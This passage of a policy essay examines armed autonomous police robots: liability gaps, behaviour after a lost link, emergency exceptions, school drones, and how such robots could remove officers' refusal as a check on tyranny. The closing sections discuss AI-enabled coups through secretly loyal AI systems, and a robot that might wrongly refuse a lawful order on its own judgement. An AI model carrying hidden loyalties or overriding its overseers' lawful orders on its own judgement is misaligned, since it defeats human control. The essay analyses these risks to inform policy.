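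One reply is that the law can make someone pay even if they are not to blame. Under *strict liability*, a person who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however carefully he built the cage. A legislature could likewise make the city, the manufacturer or both pay for every wrongful killing by an autonomous robot.

Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund to compensate victims of police robots, modelled on the programme that Congress created in the 1980s for people injured by vaccines. That programme pays without requiring proof of fault and gets its money from a tax on vaccines. Manufacturers and police departments would finance the new fund. Victims would claim against it rather than against an officer, so qualified immunity would not apply. Regulators could set a higher tax for products with weaker safeguards or more past claims.

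This would fill much of the gap, and a bereaved family might get money sooner than by suing a police officer today. But it could also lead a city to treat wrongful deaths as an operating cost. If autonomous drones saved the city $20 million a year in salaries and wrongly killed two people a year, at $5 million in compensation each, the city would still be $10 million better off. Higher payments would change the total, but the city would still be weighing deaths against savings.

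Paying a family also does not explain why someone died or condemn the person responsible. The argument about the gap is partly right here, though its supporters often overstate it. A chief who knew that the drone mistook tools for guns and sent it out anyway could face criminal charges for recklessness. And the law often holds no one responsible when humans shoot, since very few American officers are charged after a killing. An officer who makes a reasonable mistake may not deserve any blame.

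Still, investigators can ask that officer what he saw and why he fired, compare his answer with the video, and dismiss or prosecute him if he lied or acted recklessly. An autonomous drone's log may show only that an object passed a threshold. Investigators would then have to ask why someone chose that threshold, and the answer would have nothing to do with the workman.

The gap is therefore a strong reason not to let police use such drones under present American law, but it would not justify a permanent ban, because legislatures can change who is liable. They could even make a named official answer for each autonomous shot as though she had fired it herself. An official who faced prison for a drone's mistake would probably want to approve each shot first, so the drone would no longer decide alone.

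## Emergencies, and police forces that cannot refuse an order

An official can approve each shot only while she has a link to the robot. Suppose a man is killing people in a shopping centre and the police have sent in an armed ground robot. Its operator sees him shoot two people and is about to fire when the radio link fails. The robot still has a clear view of the man, nobody is standing behind him, and the nearest officer is a minute away. If the law forbids the robot to fire by itself, it will not shoot, and the man will have time to reload.

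This is probably the hardest case for the prohibition. The operator has already identified the man, nothing milder is likely to stop him in time, and a minute's delay may lead to several deaths. Many people who oppose autonomous police weapons would want an exception here. But "emergency" can cover many other situations, and police could later apply an exception written for the shopping centre to a protest.

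### What a robot should do when the link fails

A robot allowed to fire by itself saves more lives than a human-operated one only if it is already in the right place, the link to its operator fails just when the attacker is about to kill, and no officer is close enough to stop him.

Suppose, for illustration, that police send armed robots to 1,000 incidents and lose the link in 20. In one of those 20, an attacker is killing people, and the robot saves two lives by firing. In the other 19 there is nobody it should shoot, but it kills someone 5 per cent of the time, which comes to about one wrongful death. The exception would save more people than it wrongly killed as long as the robot made this mistake less than about 10 per cent of the time.

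This assumes the robot judges as well without the link, which is unlikely. A plain-clothes officer may have come in through a back door, or a bystander may have picked up the attacker's rifle, as Johnny Hurley did in Arvada. The police outside might know this but have no way to tell the robot.

People could also trigger the exception on purpose. A hacker could jam the signal, and a commander tired of waiting for a cautious operator could switch off the radio. The robot's log might record only a lost connection.

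Police can often prevent a lost connection by having a bomb disposal robot trail a fibre-optic cable or using a second robot in a stairwell to relay the signal. Heyns treats such precautions as part of the right to life, because it is often too late to put things right once somebody is considering whether to use force. He cites *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), in which British soldiers had shot three IRA members in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that a bomb was about to go off. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had acted in good faith, but still found a violation because the authorities had organised and controlled the operation badly. A police force that sent an armed robot into a concrete basement without testing its radio could lose on the same reasoning, even if it faced a real emergency in the last few seconds.

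Links will still fail sometimes, so engineers have to settle in advance what the robot does next.

| After the link fails | What the robot decides | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It locks its weapon and waits | Nothing | The attacker goes on killing |
| It locks its weapon but keeps its siren and lights on | Nothing about force | The attacker ignores it, or shoots at it and hits somebody else |
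| For ten seconds, it may fire at the man its operator had selected, if he raises his rifle | Whether this is the same man and still a threat | It confuses him with someone else, or misreads a surrender |
| It selects a person and fires | Everything | It kills someone whom no human had considered |

The third arrangement has a military precedent. Under a 2012 US Defense Department directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles that lost contact could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. For police, this would be the narrowest exception that covers the shopping centre case, though it would not help if the attacker appeared only after the link had failed. The robot would still make part of the decision to use force, so anyone who opposes all killing by machine would have to reject even this exception.

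### What an emergency changes in law

In American law, *exigent circumstances* excuse police from a procedure, most often obtaining a warrant, when they have no time for it. In *Case v. Montana* (2026), officers entered William Case's house without a warrant after his former girlfriend reported that he was threatening to kill himself. One of them shot and wounded him when he appeared from behind a closet curtain. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the officers could enter without a warrant because they had good reason to believe that he urgently needed help. It did not decide whether the shooting was lawful, which a court would still have to judge by the test in *Graham*.

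The facts of an emergency can satisfy this test, but an emergency doesn't lower the standard. A man firing into a crowd is an immediate threat, and *Garner* requires a warning only when one is feasible. Under California's penal code, a threat is imminent only if someone has the ability, opportunity and apparent intent to kill or seriously injure immediately. Fear of future harm is not enough, however likely the harm is. Heyns interprets international law similarly, and says that "imminent" is a matter of seconds, not hours.

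Legislators can also provide for emergencies by permitting certain equipment or a certain use of it. Under California's AB 481, a council may approve a police robot only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. Some cities' own rules let police use unapproved equipment in an emergency and report it afterwards. Mondaq notes that police relying on the emergency exception in Massachusetts's H.5444 would still need a warrant wherever the constitution requires one. None of these provisions changes when police may kill. A council's approval only lets the police own a robot and use it for the approved purposes.

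H.5444 leaves a larger gap because it exempts operations by the Massachusetts National Guard, which governors call out during riots and disasters. The state could therefore put armed robots on the streets in the same crises in which the bill would restrict its police.

When an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend some rights, such as freedom of assembly, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government may never suspend the right to life. Under Principle 8 of the UN Basic Principles, no public emergency justifies departing from the rules on police use of force and firearms.

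Heyns warned governments not to use emergencies or terrorism as a pretext for giving police unchecked powers. He also worried about laws that grant officers immunity for killings. He thought these laws create something worse than a small state of emergency, because a government must meet strict conditions to declare a real one, and the right to life still applies during it.

Even a right that a government cannot suspend has limits. The Covenant forbids only *arbitrary* killing, and a shot that would be arbitrary on a quiet street may be justified during an armed uprising. This is only because people in an uprising may pose a greater threat, since proclaiming an emergency doesn't make any particular person dangerous.

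A more serious argument is that the emergency has become a war, in which soldiers may attack people for being enemy fighters. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that in war, the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary. In October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, after American forces began killing people on boats they suspected of smuggling. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said the strikes violated human rights law.

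A government cannot create an armed conflict just by announcing one, because the fighting has to be intense and the other side organised. A 1977 treaty on civil wars expressly excludes riots and sporadic violence. But robots could act on a false claim of armed conflict within minutes, and courts may take years to reject it. American courts are also unlikely to enforce the Covenant directly, because the United States declared when ratifying it that its main articles need further legislation to take effect there.

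A declaration could also transfer the decision to machines without anyone making such a claim. Suppose a city's robot policy lets the police chief "adjust operating modes" in an emergency. After a night of looting, the mayor declares an emergency, and the chief switches the armed robots to a mode in which they fire without approval. Officers assume the declaration allows this. In practice, the robots now decide when to use lethal force, although no legislature has authorized it. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that no declaration changes who must decide to use lethal force.

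### School shootings and armed drones

Emergencies also influence what police buy. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon announced that it was developing a drone with a Taser to stop mass shootings. The company's ethics board had recently advised against even a limited police trial of such a drone. Axon reconsidered only after nine of the board's twelve members resigned, according to Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing* (2022).

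Uvalde was an odd argument for the drone, because the police there already had enough weapons. Hundreds of officers came to the school, but their leadership and their willingness to go in failed, and they took 77 minutes to confront the gunman. A supporter could fairly answer that fear would not have kept a remote-controlled drone out of the classroom, but its operator would still have needed somebody to give the order.

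Axon has never ruled the idea out. Isaacs and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was still a possibility. They added that Axon had bought a company whose drones could carry a "sound distraction system" that fires five very loud shots, at 165 decibels each. Tripathy (2026) reports in *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* that Axon agreed in November 2026 to raise its stake in Skydio to about 37 per cent. Axon said in its announcement that Skydio had more than 1,500 public safety customers. It promised faster responses and earlier video, and did not mention arming the drones.

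Campus Guardian Angel, a start-up in Austin, Texas, has already equipped a school with drones that can use force. Its founder had the idea after seeing how well small drones worked against soldiers in Ukraine, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. The drones can distract an attacker with sirens and flashing lights, shoot an irritant at him or ram him. Deltona High School in Florida began using the system in autumn 2026, while at least five other schools in the programme had not yet started, according to Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026).

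When a teacher presses an alarm button, human pilots in Austin, more than 1,000 miles away, take control of these drones and try to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. The pilots are company employees, not police officers. Roebuck reports that the company asks police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. Because people control the drones, a ban on autonomous force would not affect the system, even though the police may have no say in the decision to use force in an emergency.

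The company's main argument is speed. One of its officials says in WSVN's *Drone program expands to new Florida districts* (2026) that school shootings typically last 120 seconds and so end before police arrive in force. If the pilots can get a drone there within 15 seconds, this is also an argument against autonomy, because a machine that decided instantly could save only the part of those 15 seconds not spent flying.

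There is no evidence yet that the drones would stop a real attacker. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that nobody had used them in a school shooting by May 2026. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the approach rests on assumptions that don't match how such attacks happen. EFF points out that the demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and asks what happens if an attacker shoots at a drone while children are running away behind it.

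Politicians have backed drones in schools before there is much evidence that they work. Florida and Georgia each approved about $550,000 for trials, and Florida's legislature authorised trials in three more districts before the first school had started. A committee of the US House of Representatives wants schools to be able to spend federal safety grants on "non-lethal" drones. Few legislators want to vote against something that might save children. But a school that buys drones for an emergency will also have them the rest of the time, and somebody may suggest using them to break up a fight.

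### Why a ruler needs people who will obey

These emergencies were real. A ruler who wanted to turn the police on the public could declare an emergency whether or not there was one, so an exception for declared emergencies would be in the hands of the very person it ought to restrain. This leads to the most far-reaching argument against autonomous police robots:

1. A ruler who wants to use violence against the public needs many people to carry it out.
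2. Some of them may refuse, and a ruler who expects this will be more careful about what he orders.
3. Autonomous robots could carry out the violence without those people.
4. So a large force of such robots would remove a check on tyranny.

Like the argument from dignity, this argument doesn't depend on robots making mistakes. A robot that never misidentified anyone would be more useful to a tyrant than an unreliable one.

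Some officers have famously refused orders to attack. In February 1986, during mass protests against Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, Colonel Antonio Sotelo of the air force received orders to attack a rebel camp with his helicopters. He landed there and joined the rebels instead, and Marcos fled the country the next day. Autonomous aircraft with the same orders would presumably have attacked the camp. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

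In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupying powers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces changed sides. The defections may not have caused the success, because soldiers also desert a government they expect to fall. But a government whose forces cannot desert would have less reason to fear falling.

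*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends this reasoning to artificial intelligence. Anyone who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a head of government or a few people at an AI company might no longer need them. The paper's main concerns are AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secretly built-in loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. It deals mainly with armies and with AI far more capable than a patrol robot needs, but police matter too, because rulers often send them against protesters before calling on the army.

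### How much protection refusal gives

People often do not refuse orders to kill. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion ordered his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, but said that older men who did not feel up to it could step out. Most of the policemen were middle-aged and had no long history as fanatics. Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), found that about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped out at first. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. Browning estimates that even later no more than a fifth of the shooters avoided taking part.

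One refusal may also change nothing. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced and later imprisoned him, and his army took part in the massacre under other officers. Rulers can also choose people who are unlikely to refuse. When protests broke out in Bahrain in 2011, the monarchy relied on forces recruited largely from the Sunni minority and from abroad, and they stayed loyal.

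Refusing orders does not always protect the public. When right-wing troops marched into Berlin in March 1920 to overthrow the elected government, the army's leaders helped the coup by refusing to fight them. The coup failed after four days because workers went on strike and civil servants refused to carry out its orders.

The second premise therefore holds only some of the time. The possibility of refusal still matters a great deal, because a ruler usually cannot know beforehand whether his forces will obey. Replacing ordinary police with robots would remove a barrier, but not a dependable one.

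Even remote-controlled robots reduce the number of officers who could refuse an order. Isaacs and colleagues cite predictions that one officer could supervise dozens of police robots. A ruler who needs 1,000 officers to clear a square has to rely on many people he has never met. If one officer can supervise 50 robots, he needs only 20 officers and can choose them for their loyalty. Fully autonomous robots might reduce this to a few technicians, but most of the reduction would come from remote control.

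The remaining 20 may also be less likely to refuse than officers in the square, because they see the crowd on a screen and only confirm what the software proposes. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest voltage, compared with 16 of 40 when he was in the same room. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only helped, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Some participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

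Milgram also found that refusal spreads. When two other people secretly working for him refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the highest voltage. Twenty operators in one room could influence each other in the same way. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that sharing a decision among several people at a distance might lead to calmer decisions, though it might also make each person feel less responsible. Robots running the same software would all obey or all refuse, so they would not influence one another this way.

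Requiring a person to command every shot would preserve more of the check than one would expect from these numbers. One operator can watch 50 robots drive across a square but cannot aim 50 guns at once, so a ruler who wanted to fire on a whole crowd quickly would still need many operators, any of whom could stop. This is a strong reason to require a human command for each shot rather than accept one person's approval for a whole fleet.

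The danger is also remote at present. Very few police robots carry weapons, and even autonomous ones need people to charge and repair them, and those people could also refuse. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so nobody could turn them all on the public with one order. That protection would be weaker if most of them bought armed robots from the same supplier, because one company's software could then control robots in thousands of cities. Even legislators who think this unlikely have a reason to act early. They can correct most bad policies after seeing the results, but they could not vote to disarm a fleet that had been used to remove them from power.

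### Building refusal into a robot

Engineers could try to make robots that disobey unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law even when their commanders do not. Anthropic has attempted something similar with its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the model should behave, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

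Such a safeguard might work where human officers would have obeyed, because a robot does not fear prison and has no career to protect. But the safeguard depends on whoever controls the software. A ruler who cannot persuade 1,000 officers might need to persuade only one company to change its model or supply a different one. Anthropic's document covers its mainline models but not all of its specialised ones.

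A robot that refuses orders on political grounds would also be making a judgement that nobody elected it to make. If it mistook a mob for peaceful protesters, it might disobey a lawful order to protect a minority from them. The risk is smaller if the robot can refuse to shoot but can never start shooting on its own, as with a governor on a remote-controlled weapon.

A ruler would then have to overcome both the operators and the governor. He could still order the manufacturer to remove the governor in a software update. A law could make that harder to do quietly by requiring a court and an independent inspector to approve each new version before the weapon accepts it. This would not help if the ruler also controlled the court and the inspector.
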